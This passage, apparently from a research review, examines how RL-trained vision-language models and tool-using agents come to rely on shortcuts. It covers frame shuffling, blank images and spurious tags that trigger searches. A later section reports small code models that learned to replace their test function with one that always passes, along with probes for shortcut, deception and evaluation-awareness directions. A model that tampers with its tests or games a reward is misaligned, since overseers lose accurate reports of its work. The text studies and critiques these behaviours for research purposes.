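A model can answer many NExT-QA questions without knowing the order of the frames. *Lost in Time* (2024) reports that Tarsier-34B, a video model, answered 79.0% of NExT-QA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points when the frames were shuffled and by 1.4 when they were reversed. It still scored 71.3% with one random frame and 47.6% with no frames, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o did better on NExT-QA with shuffled frames than with ordered ones.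 Xu used only questions about order and progression, which should depend on order more than NExT-QA as a whole does, but does not report how many of the 640 require it.

Models also tolerate shuffling without this kind of training. Two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks, according to *What Happens When* (2025). *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score on a set of emotion clips went from 0.5511 to 0.5538 when the frames were shuffled. Networks trained only on video scored much lower on the same kind of clips after shuffling, so the order contained useful information that Qwen3-VL wasn't using. Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, so these figures are not shuffle scores. They are still consistent with the high shuffle score before onset, when three quarters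 of the answers already stayed the same after shuffling.

A model that ignores the order of the frames may still use their content. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three recent models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. Removing the frames that showed the key event lowered it by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points on a subset of the questions. These models relied more on the content of the frames than on their order. A high shuffle score is weak evidence that a model has stopped using the video, and blank frames would be a better test.

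The shuffle score can also rise because a model has improved. A model that is nearly evenly split between two options may switch after any change to the input, even an irrelevant one. As training makes it more reliable on questions that can be answered without knowing the frame order, it will more often answer correctly in both the original and shuffled order. At the plateau, 78% of all answers were both correct and unchanged. The published accuracies are for the plateaus, so we can't tell how much of the rise between steps 16 and 24 came with better answers. A useful control would sample slightly different frames from the same video and keep them in order. If answers became equally stable under that change, the model had mainly become more consistent.

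### Penalising unchanged answers

Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh,

where h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling, and 0 otherwise. The strength λ was 0, 1 or 2. For answers in the right format, the rewards are:

| Answer to the original video | Answer to the shuffled video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
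| Correct | The same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ at 1 or 2, a correct answer gets a lower reward than a wrong one if the model still answers correctly when the frames are shuffled. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers on questions that don't depend on frame order.

Stronger penalties lowered the shuffle score. The first three results in the next table come from Xu, and the last three are calculated from them by subtraction. All are shares of the 640 questions, averaged over the plateau.

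| λ | Shuffle score | Accuracy | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the shuffle score fell by 0.43 and accuracy by 0.27. Xu takes the smaller fall in accuracy as a sign that the penalty removed the inflated part and that the remaining accuracy depends on the video.

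The breakdown doesn't support this well. The share of changed answers rose by 43 percentage points, but only 13 of those points were correct answers and 30 were wrong. Accuracy is measured on the original videos, where the frames are in the right order. A model that had learned to use the order should have done at least as well on them as before, but this model did much worse.

The size of the penalty could explain part of the damage. With perfect formatting, the model trained at λ = 2 would earn an average of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.38 = −0.165 on these questions, while a model that got every question wrong would earn 0.1.

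The penalty also uses the same kind of shuffling as the test, so the shuffle score is no longer an independent measure once the penalty is part of training. A model could learn to recognise shuffled videos and choose a different option whenever it received one. It would earn the full reward on every question it answered correctly, and its shuffle score would be low, even if it never used the order of the frames to work out an answer. Tests that aren't part of the penalty, such as removing the key event, would help to distinguish this shortcut from real use of the video.

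At λ = 1, the shuffle score rose to about 0.89, nearly as high as without a penalty, and then fell to 0.67. At λ = 2, it fell earlier and fluctuated more. Xu compares the rise and fall at λ = 1 to hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history, but only as an analogy. Xu also relates it to language models that tamper with coding tests less for a while and then more again. Each penalty strength was run only once, so the pattern may not recur. Xu also found some differences in the networks' middle layers, but they were within sampling variability.

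### Before, during and after onset

To find out whether timing matters, Xu took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps at λ = 1:

| Start of the penalty | Shuffle score under the penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Before onset | Fell to 0.60 by the end |
| During onset | Fell to about 0.74–0.78 |
| After the plateau formed | Stayed at about 0.78–0.88 |

Xu concludes that a modest penalty works best during a critical window around and before onset. If this is right, it would favour checking reliance early in training over repairing the model afterwards.

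The evidence for a window is thin, however. The three runs began at different levels, so the late run had further to fall. A bigger problem is that the run with λ = 1 from the first step used the same seed and penalty, and its shuffle score still climbed to 0.89 even though the penalty was in place well before onset. An early penalty therefore doesn't reliably prevent the rise. The score in that run later fell to 0.67 within 150 steps, so a high score isn't permanent, and 50 steps may have been too few for the late run.

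There is still a good reason to expect a late penalty to work slowly. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the probability that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures as

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the probability that any one answer succeeds. We can apply the same formula to answers that do and don't receive the penalty. In a group of five, if each answer has an 80% chance of the penalty, 67% of groups contain both kinds. If the chance is 99%, only 5% do. In the other groups every answer loses the same amount, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. This is the same vanishing gradient as in the worked example with two features. Sampling more answers per question would produce more mixed groups, and a late penalty should then work faster.

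All these results come from one model and one type of penalty in a single-author preprint. Xu describes the work as a case study and does not claim that the onset step or the effect of each penalty strength would be the same in other models.

### Blank images

The idea that reinforcement learning makes these models ignore pictures comes partly from an earlier experiment. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with still images, using GRPO and a variant of it called DAPO. They then tested the models on six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, with the original image, with a plain black or white one, and with none. The average accuracies were:

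| Training | Original image | Black or white image | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

On one benchmark, MathVista, the DAPO model's score rose from 61.9% to 65.4% when it received a blank image. Gao and colleagues conclude that the training produces "blind reasoners" that treat images as noise.

Showing that the training caused this would require the same test on the untrained model, which scored 43.0% with images. Gao and colleagues don't report its score with blank images or text alone. They did hide random patches of the images from it, and its average score fell from 42.9% to 27.5%, so it was using the images. But an image with missing patches can mislead a model in ways that a blank one can't, so the two tests aren't comparable.

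Some of the benchmarks are also partly answerable from text before any reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues measured this for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model with

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, one of the benchmarks in the 2026 blank-image tests, the model scored 46.5% with the image and 39.4% without it. Chance was 26.0%, so the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy without the image. On the BLINK benchmark, it kept only 27%, although the ratio of raw accuracies was similar on both benchmarks.

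One sample answer in *Thinking with Deltas* raises a further doubt. Asked about a bar chart of sales in two stores, the model that received a blank image listed the same eight values as the model that received the chart. Nobody could guess eight numbers from the question, though Gao and colleagues call these values hallucinated. The question may have been in the model's earlier training data, or some trace of the image may have reached the model. The researchers also used another language model to shorten the answers for publication, and it may have added the values.

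The two groups' results on geometry problems also differ greatly. In the blank-image study, the GRPO model scored 40.2% on the Geometry3K benchmark with images and 34.1% from text alone. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family that scored 41.3% with images but only 10.4% without them. The models differed in size and training questions, so both results could be right, but the first is not necessarily typical.

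### Learning without images and using them anyway

Ye and colleagues distinguished between whether a model uses images when it answers and whether it learned from them during training, which a blank-image test can't separate. They trained models on geometry problems with either the real diagrams or a plain grey picture, then tested both groups with real diagrams.

Training with diagrams raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. Training with grey pictures raised it by 12.5 points, or 52% of the gain from diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on the training images. However, the 3-billion-parameter models lost nearly all of their gain when the test images were also removed, so they still needed images to answer. They had probably improved at other parts of the task, such as reasoning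 about visual information they could already extract.

Longer training can make a model worse at using images even as its benchmark score rises. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. To measure reliance on the image, the researchers also gave the models pairs of coordinate plots in which one named point had moved, and counted a pair only if both answers were correct. The untrained model solved 45.5% of the pairs. The trained models improved slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, a small but clear loss.

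These pairs avoid the main weakness of the shuffle score, because the correct answer differs between the two pictures. A model that ignores the picture and always picks its most probable answer must get at least one of the two wrong. One could build similar pairs for video by joining two clips, such as someone washing a cup and someone peeling an apple, in both orders and asking which action came first.

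### Training that increases the use of images

Ye and colleagues also found that the same algorithm can train a model to use images more if the questions require it. They showed a 7-billion-parameter model plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it in the plot.

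On plots with more points than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy was zero with grey test pictures. Four models trained on grey pictures barely improved, even when tested with real ones. The reward would have been a poor guide to this learning, because it passed 0.97 by step 13 while the model kept improving on test plots until about step 75.

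The researchers then added a caption from which the model could read the answer without using the image. The images, the reward and the number of steps stayed the same. After 30 steps the reward was as high as before, but accuracy with the image alone had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 in training without captions. This shows directly that an easy source of the answer can stop a model from learning to use a harder one.

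Developers may not need to replace all their training data. After 30 steps, the model gained 27.5 points on the denser plots when a third of the questions were of the new kind, and 33.0 points when all of them were. Training on ordinary questions alone produced no gain. The skill also carried over to separately built coordinate tasks, but hardly to tables and other kinds of plot. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for photographs or video.

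A second study, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), gives more tentative evidence on a wider range of images. A language model wrote new questions for 540 images, worded to reveal as little as possible. Without the images, six open models answered only about 1% to 9% of the questions correctly. Training Qwen3.5-4B on these questions with GRPO raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 39.3% on the hardest type, and from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4% on questions from other sources.

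Models could answer few of the new questions without the image, so the gain on them probably required using the image. The researchers warn that part of this gain may come from better formatting, and that the test had only 100 questions. The hardest type of question was also difficult to mark, since human reviewers had corrected 43% of its reference answers.

### When the image matters within an answer

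Measured reliance can also depend on when researchers test it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked a model's access to the image partway through its answers. They cut the connections from new words to the image in the model's attention layers, but kept everything the model had already computed.

In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count objects of a certain colour in one quarter of a synthetic scene. Blocking the image before the model wrote down the objects' colours lowered its accuracy, but blocking it after the model had written enough to determine the count had no measurable effect. The researchers also replaced the stored image data with data from a scene that had a different count. This shifted the model's answers towards that count when done before the model wrote the colours, but not when done afterwards.

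The model had evidently kept some visual information that its text did not contain. Osaka and colleagues gave it the same first 64 units of an answer under two conditions and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the model had had access to the image while processing the question, and from 80% to 66% when it had not.

A model that no longer needs the image late in an answer may have used it properly earlier. This doesn't affect the shuffling test, which changes the video before the answer begins. But a reliance curve based on the last words of each answer could fall during training simply because the model had learned to describe the image first.

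## Language agents that call a search tool because of a tag in the prompt

Shuffling the frames of a video tests whether a model's final answer depends on their order. Some language models take actions before they answer, such as searching the web or running a program. A cue in the prompt can change these actions without changing the answer, in which case a reward for correct answers stays the same.

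In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematical questions from DeepMath, where running code helps. They trained the agent with GRPO for 30 steps of 64 questions each, so it saw each question about twice. An answer earned a reward of 1 if another language model judged it correct and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for tool calls.

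In each run, the researchers added one tag to every question of one kind. Three tags were loosely associated with searching: a line naming the question's source as "WEB_INDEX_742", the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the line that opens a Python script, and the word "CODE". None of the tags indicates whether a question needs a tool.

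### Defining and measuring the effect

Yang and colleagues say that an agent has a spurious correlation between a tag a and a tool T if two conditions hold for a question x:

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)  and  P(R = 1 | x, T) ≤ P(R = 1 | x, not T).

Here π is the agent's probability of choosing the tool, and R is the reward. The first condition means the tag makes the agent much more likely to call the tool, though the definition sets no threshold for "much". The second means calling the tool doesn't make a correct answer more likely. For the second condition, the researchers relied on using mathematical questions, which a web search should seldom help to answer. They didn't test this by forcing the agent to search.

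To measure the effect, they gave the agent the same questions with and without the tag and calculated

ΔTool = tool-call rate with the tag − tool-call rate without it.

The subtraction separates reliance on the tag from a general habit of calling tools, which is common after this kind of training. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers raised the number of tool-call turns from 2.2 to 6.8 in a model of the same size and family. Such an increase would appear in both versions of each question and cancel out.

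### Web searches for school arithmetic

The next table shows results for agents that were trained with a search-related tag on every factual question and on no math questions. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems that was not part of training.

| Tag | Test questions | Searches without → with tag | Accuracy without → with tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
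| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

The web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points in the agent trained with tags and by 1.4 points in an agent trained without them, so nearly all of the effect came from training with the tag.

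Accuracy barely changed when the tag made the agent search. It fell by 1.4 points, which is less than the sampling error if the test had 500 questions, as the rounding of the published accuracies suggests. The same tag had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 3.4 points with hardly any searches, so searching may not have caused even this small drop. An agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, which adds time and fees that the accuracy score doesn't show.

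The meaning of the 40.1% figure is less clear. A share of 500 questions would be a multiple of 0.2%, which 40.1% is not. The figure may instead be the share of tool calls that were searches, in which case the agent could have searched on far fewer than 40% of the questions.

The answer-format tag lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on GSM8K and 8.6 on DeepMath. Part of the drop on DeepMath probably comes from the instruction itself, which also lowered the accuracy of an agent trained without tags by 5.2 points. On GSM8K, the instruction didn't lower that agent's accuracy, so the loss there came from training. Searching may not fully explain the loss, though. If the search rate is the share of questions on which the agent searched, it searched on only 9.5% of them, too few to account for a loss of 11.8 points. The agent may also have learned to answer tagged questions briefly, as if they were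 factual questions, and so reasoned less. Comparing the length of its answers with and without the tag would help test this.

Testing accuracy on tagged mathematical questions would therefore have revealed the problem with one tag but probably not with the other two. This test was not possible during training, because no mathematical question had a search-related tag then.

### Code tags and swapped tags

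The code tags had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues added them to the mathematical questions in training and then tested whether the tags made the agent run Python on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python use by 0.3 points, and the "CODE" tag raised it by 0.7. The script line raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 in an agent trained without tags.

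The researchers then swapped the tags, putting the code tags on factual questions and the search tags on mathematical ones. Across all four arrangements, only one produced a large effect:

| Training questions with the tag | Search-related tags | Code-related tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Up to 39.2 points more searches | Up to 3.5 points more searches |
| Mathematical | Up to 2.2 points more Python calls | Up to 5.2 points more Python calls |

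The code tags appeared with the factual questions as reliably as the search tags had, but the agent hardly learned to search in response to them. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tag has a much stronger effect when its meaning fits the tool.

Models can learn to rely on a tag even if it is meaningless. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune three models on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A label such as "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When the researchers moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward".

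Both findings can be right. Jia and Wu's label directly indicated the answer, and supervised training corrected the model on every example. In the tool-use study, the tag was only correlated with a type of question, and training lasted 30 steps. A tag's meaning may affect how quickly an agent learns to rely on it, in which case the agent might have come to rely on the code tags just as much with longer training. Running the swapped experiment for several hundred steps would test this.

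### How reliable the tag has to be

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-format tag appeared with a factual question in training. At 50%, the tag carried no information about the type of question.

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
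| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect was clear at 80% and absent at 70%. With fewer exceptions, the agent had fewer chances to earn reward by solving a tagged problem without searching. But each row comes from one training run with one tag, so the true change could be more gradual or could occur at a different point for other tags. Jia and Wu also found that models followed their label more as it became more reliable, and that models differed in how reliable the label had to be before they followed it strongly.

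Exceptions in just 2% of training levels had a bigger effect in CoinRun, where an agent that ran past the coin lost its reward. An agent that searches unnecessarily can still earn full reward, so exceptions in the training data correct it only weakly.

### Does competence make shortcuts more likely?

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool that it has learned to use well. In their validation curves, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45% and 50%. The agent came to associate tags with searching, which it had learned, but not with Python. The researchers suggest that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable to these shortcuts.

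The experiment has one task the agent learned and one it didn't, so any other difference between the tasks could explain the result. For example, an agent can type any question into a search engine, including a mathematical one, but there is rarely an obvious program to write for a factual question. Code tags might therefore have had little effect on factual questions even if the agent had become an expert at using Python.

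"Competence" may also be the wrong word for what differed. After training without tags, the agent was about equally good at both tasks, answering 55.2% of the Natural Questions test set and 56.4% of the DeepMath test set correctly. Its accuracy had risen from 25.4% on Natural Questions but had started at 58.2% on DeepMath. The results fit the idea that the agent comes to associate a tag with behaviour that training is changing, whatever its level of skill. The researchers don't report how often the agent used Python on the mathematical questions, so its failure to learn the tool is inferred from its accuracy.

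One way to test these explanations is to add the tag when training an agent that can already search well. The tag should produce a strong shortcut if competence matters, but a weak one if change matters. Another useful experiment would be to replace DeepMath with calculations that the model can't do unaided but can easily do in Python, such as multiplying very long numbers. The agent should then learn to use the interpreter, which would allow a fair test of whether the code tags have an effect.

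Other work gives no general support for the claim. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems with and without irrelevant numbers, such as values for variables that the problem never uses. They measured

(accuracy on original problems − accuracy with irrelevant numbers) / accuracy on original problems.

The measured harm from irrelevant numbers in the prompt fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of GRPO. Unlike the tags on the questions, these numbers were not a cue for reward, but further reinforcement learning still reduced their influence. In another setting, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that shortcuts became more common as tasks became more complex, and one would not expect models to be most competent on complex tasks.

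### Penalising unnecessary calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call during training. The judge received the question, the type of tool and the request sent to it. It labelled a call necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool. The reward became

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

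A correct answer with one unnecessary search earns 0.5. With two, it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer without any.

Agents trained with this reward and a search-related tag rarely searched on mathematical questions. With the web-index tag, the search rate on GSM8K was 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8% with the tag and 88.8% without it. The researchers conclude that the penalty removes the shortcut without harming performance. Accuracy on the mathematical tests held up in most comparisons, but small differences between runs mean little, since the three agents trained with search tags and no penalty ranged from 84.4% to 93.4% accuracy on untagged GSM8K questions.

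The published results don't show whether these agents still searched when they needed to. In training, the search tags appeared only on factual questions, so the agents were never penalized for searching because of a tag on a mathematical question. They may have learned to judge whether a question needs a search, or they may have searched less on every question. Their search rate and accuracy on factual questions would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report neither for the agents trained with the penalty.

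Errors by the judge could train an agent to search too little. If the judge wrongly labels a fraction m of the useful searches as unnecessary, each useful search loses 0.5m of reward on average, so searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5m. With m = 0.4, for example, the average penalty is 0.2, and the agent would lose reward by making a search that raises its chance of success from 60% to 75%. The judge's standard also depends on which model counts as the "competent model", since a larger model may know a fact that the agent has to look up.

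Other ways of discouraging tool use carry a similar risk. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found that prompts against unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. Some training methods, such as OTC (summarised in *Learning When Not to Act*, 2026), lower the reward for excessive calls without having a judge check whether each one was needed.

An alternative is to measure what the agent can do without the tool. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. *ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use tools for examining images. It compares a model's attempts with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins, then gives extra reward for successful tool use on questions that the model rarely answers correctly without a tool. Both methods base the need for a tool on the abilities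 of the model being trained, but neither tests whether the model relies on tags.

### Running the same pairs at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues measured reliance on the tags after training, so their results don't show when it began. To find out, one could save a checkpoint every two or three steps and follow this procedure:

1. Choose a fixed set of mathematical questions that don't need a search and factual questions that do.
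2. Prepare three versions of each question: one without a tag, one with the training tag, and one with an unfamiliar tag of similar length.
3. Run every checkpoint on all versions with the same settings, and record whether the agent searches at least once and whether its answer is correct.
4. Do the same for an agent trained without tags.
5. Plot both search rates as well as their difference, next to accuracy on the factual questions.

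If b questions lead to a search only with the tag, c only without it, and there are n questions in all, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With n = 500, b = 50 and c = 5, the difference is 9 percentage points and the standard error is 1.4 points. A test of this size could therefore detect the shortcut well before it reached the levels in the published results. Estimating how much the shortcut's onset varies would still require several training runs.

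The curves would also test the competence explanation, which predicts that the tag's influence grows only after the agent has become good at searching. The factual questions would reveal the opposite fault, failing to search when the tag is missing. Jia and Wu found a similar fault in one experiment. Models that had always seen the label on the correct option answered only 32% to 41% of multiple-choice GSM8K questions correctly without it, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with a label that was right half the time.

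Other studies have used paired prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) deliberately rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers when a cue in the prompt pointed to them. One such cue was a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The influence of the cues rose from about 10% before this training to more than 99% after it. On prompts without cues, accuracy fell only from 73% to 65%.

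They found that comparing prompts with and without a cue can underestimate how much a model relies on the cue. If a model always follows the cue but would have chosen the cued answer anyway on 20% of questions, its answer changes on only the other 80%, so the test puts its reliance at 80%. They therefore pointed the cue at two different answers in turn and counted the model as influenced if it followed the cue both times. The tool-use test largely avoids this problem because the agent rarely searches on math questions without the tag.

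*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) plots a model's behaviour over training steps with and without an arbitrary opening phrase. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the prompt contained an instruction used in training, and almost never when it didn't. Testing only without the instruction would have missed the behaviour.

Paired prompts can test only cues that somebody suspects. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require a suspected cue, tested on models that had learned to copy an answer disguised as a problem's identification number. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning at various points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much reward it earned. A model that copies the answer needs little of its reasoning, so it earns reward early. A score based on these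 measurements rose sharply during training once the model began to exploit the number, and stayed flat for a model trained without it. The length of the reasoning changed similarly in both models. The researchers confirmed the copying by replacing the number with a wrong answer.

That method might not detect an unnecessary search, because the agent can still do all the required reasoning. For tags, Jia and Wu suggest starting with the training data. Developers can list the fields that the model sees, find those that best predict the target, and then move or remove each one while keeping the question the same. For an agent with tools, the target would be the tool that each training question calls for, and the web-index tag would have been the best predictor.

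## Language models that game tests and judges

When the cue is a tag in the prompt, researchers can delete it and see whether the model still searches. Some shortcuts have no cue to delete because they are things the model does, such as tampering with the tests that score its code or adding a phrase that raises a judge's score. Researchers track these shortcuts through training by measuring the model's internal activations or counting features of its output.

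### Small models that can change their own tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used GRPO to train two small language models to solve programming problems, mostly of medium and high difficulty. The models were Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion). An answer received a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The researchers deliberately left a security hole that let a model replace the function that ran the tests, but they never suggested doing so in the prompt.

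Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds:

1. **Failure, up to about step 10.** From the first step, many answers replaced the test function. But the new tests made real checks, which the model's own code failed, so these answers earned only 0.5.
2. **Retreat, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
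3. **Return, from about step 25.** The models replaced the tests again, this time with a function that reported success without checking anything. Wrong code then earned the full 3.5, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training.

The last phase looks like real progress in the reward, since a tampering answer and a correct one both earn 3.5. After training, Phi-4-mini tampered on 99.9% of test problems when it could. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access to the tests.

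Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking, but the models may have just been writing tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a similar environment, where the prompt names the test function without showing it. A model could reasonably respond by writing that function, and an honest programmer would also write tests that can fail. Wu and Tang adapted their environment from *Steering RL Training*, which reports that a different model, Qwen3-4B, began to overwrite the tests regularly only after it discovered the loophole in training. If the early attempts were honest, the "rebound" is when the models first cheated.

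### When honest answers earn too little

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because solving problems honestly earned so little reward, so they first trained both models on easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still reached it.

They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the shorter the retreat and the sooner the tampering took over, in both models. This is good causal evidence, because the limit reduced the benefit of honest answers but left the reward for tampering unchanged.

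GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem, which helps explain the result. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one problem, and one of them tampers successfully. If the other 15 all fail, the tampering answer has an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, its advantage falls to 0.88. Each of the eight honest answers has the same advantage, so training also strengthens honest solving. Honest answers rarely succeed on hard problems, so successful tampering there gets most of the reinforcement.

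Wu and Tang also suggest that honest attempts during the retreat taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which made their later tampering more effective. Their experiment with the limit gives some evidence against this, because reducing what the models learned from correct answers made the tampering come sooner instead of delaying it. The models may simply have come across a test function that always passes, which GRPO then reinforced strongly.

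### Building a "shortcut" direction

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Tang looked for a direction in these hidden states that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, both speakers mention that a metric rewards closing support tickets, but one plans to close tickets without fixing anything and the other plans to fix the underlying problem.

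They ran 60 of the pairs through the model, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, and averaged the differences:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for the shortcut sentence in pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the one for its partner, and N is the number of pairs. They used layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the network. The shortcut score of any other hidden state h is its dot product with the direction, s = h · d.

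Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and two pairs of sentences gave differences of (3, 1) and (1, −1). The direction is the average of these differences, (2, 0). A hidden state of (4, 5) then scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 8, while (1, 9) scores 2.

The shortcut sentence scored higher along the direction in all 20 held-out pairs. When the researchers recomputed the direction from the trained models, it was almost parallel to the original (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). They could therefore use one fixed direction throughout training, much as Beylier and colleagues used one fixed set of observations.

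The average shortcut score rose during training in models with access to the tests, along with the rate of tampering, but stayed level in models without access. In the models with access, answers that involved tampering scored higher than other answers. Wu and Tang built two more directions in the same way, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. The deception score rose only modestly, while the evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly changed in Llama.

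They suggest from this comparison that the models represent tampering more as opportunistic shortcut-taking than as deliberate deception. That conclusion is premature, because the deception direction was built from ordinary sentences and may be poor at detecting deception in code. If so, its low scores show little about what the models represent.

### Does the signal come before the behaviour?

A shortcut score would be most useful if it rose before tampering did. Wu and Tang show that the two rise together, but this would happen even if the score could not be used to predict tampering. Suppose answers that involve tampering score 5 on average, all others average 3, and neither average changes during training. If the share of answers that involve tampering grows from 10% to 90%, the overall average rises from 3.2 to 4.8 only because the mix of answers has changed.

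An early warning would have to appear in answers that contain no tampering. Researchers could plot the scores of those answers separately and check whether they rise before step 25. The best period to examine is the retreat, when the models left the tests alone. If the score stayed high then, it would be measuring something other than tampering that had already happened.

The description of the training penalty appears to misstate which token the score comes from. It says the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but all answers to a prompt share that token and everything before it, so they would all have the same score. The penalty depends on how far an answer's score is above its group's average, so it would be zero for every answer. Since training with the penalty had large effects, the researchers probably scored a token in the answer instead.

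If the score comes from the answer's last token, it describes an answer the model has already written, so it may reflect the tampering code itself. A program can detect that code more directly by reading the answer.

The model's hidden state at the prompt's last token could still be worth tracking as a possible warning of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty on changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, which doesn't directly restrict the model's answers. On three tasks, the penalty kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. How a model processes the prompt therefore seems to affect whether it learns to hack. These results don't show that the hidden state at the last token predicts hacking, but one could test this by comparing that state at each checkpoint with the hacking rate later in training.

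The direction of weight updates is another internal signal, and using it doesn't require anyone to choose a concept. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the main directions changed substantially more in runs with hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions found in clean training delayed the hacking.

### Penalising the shortcut score

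Wu and Tang used the shortcut score to change the reward before GRPO computed the advantages. For each answer they calculated

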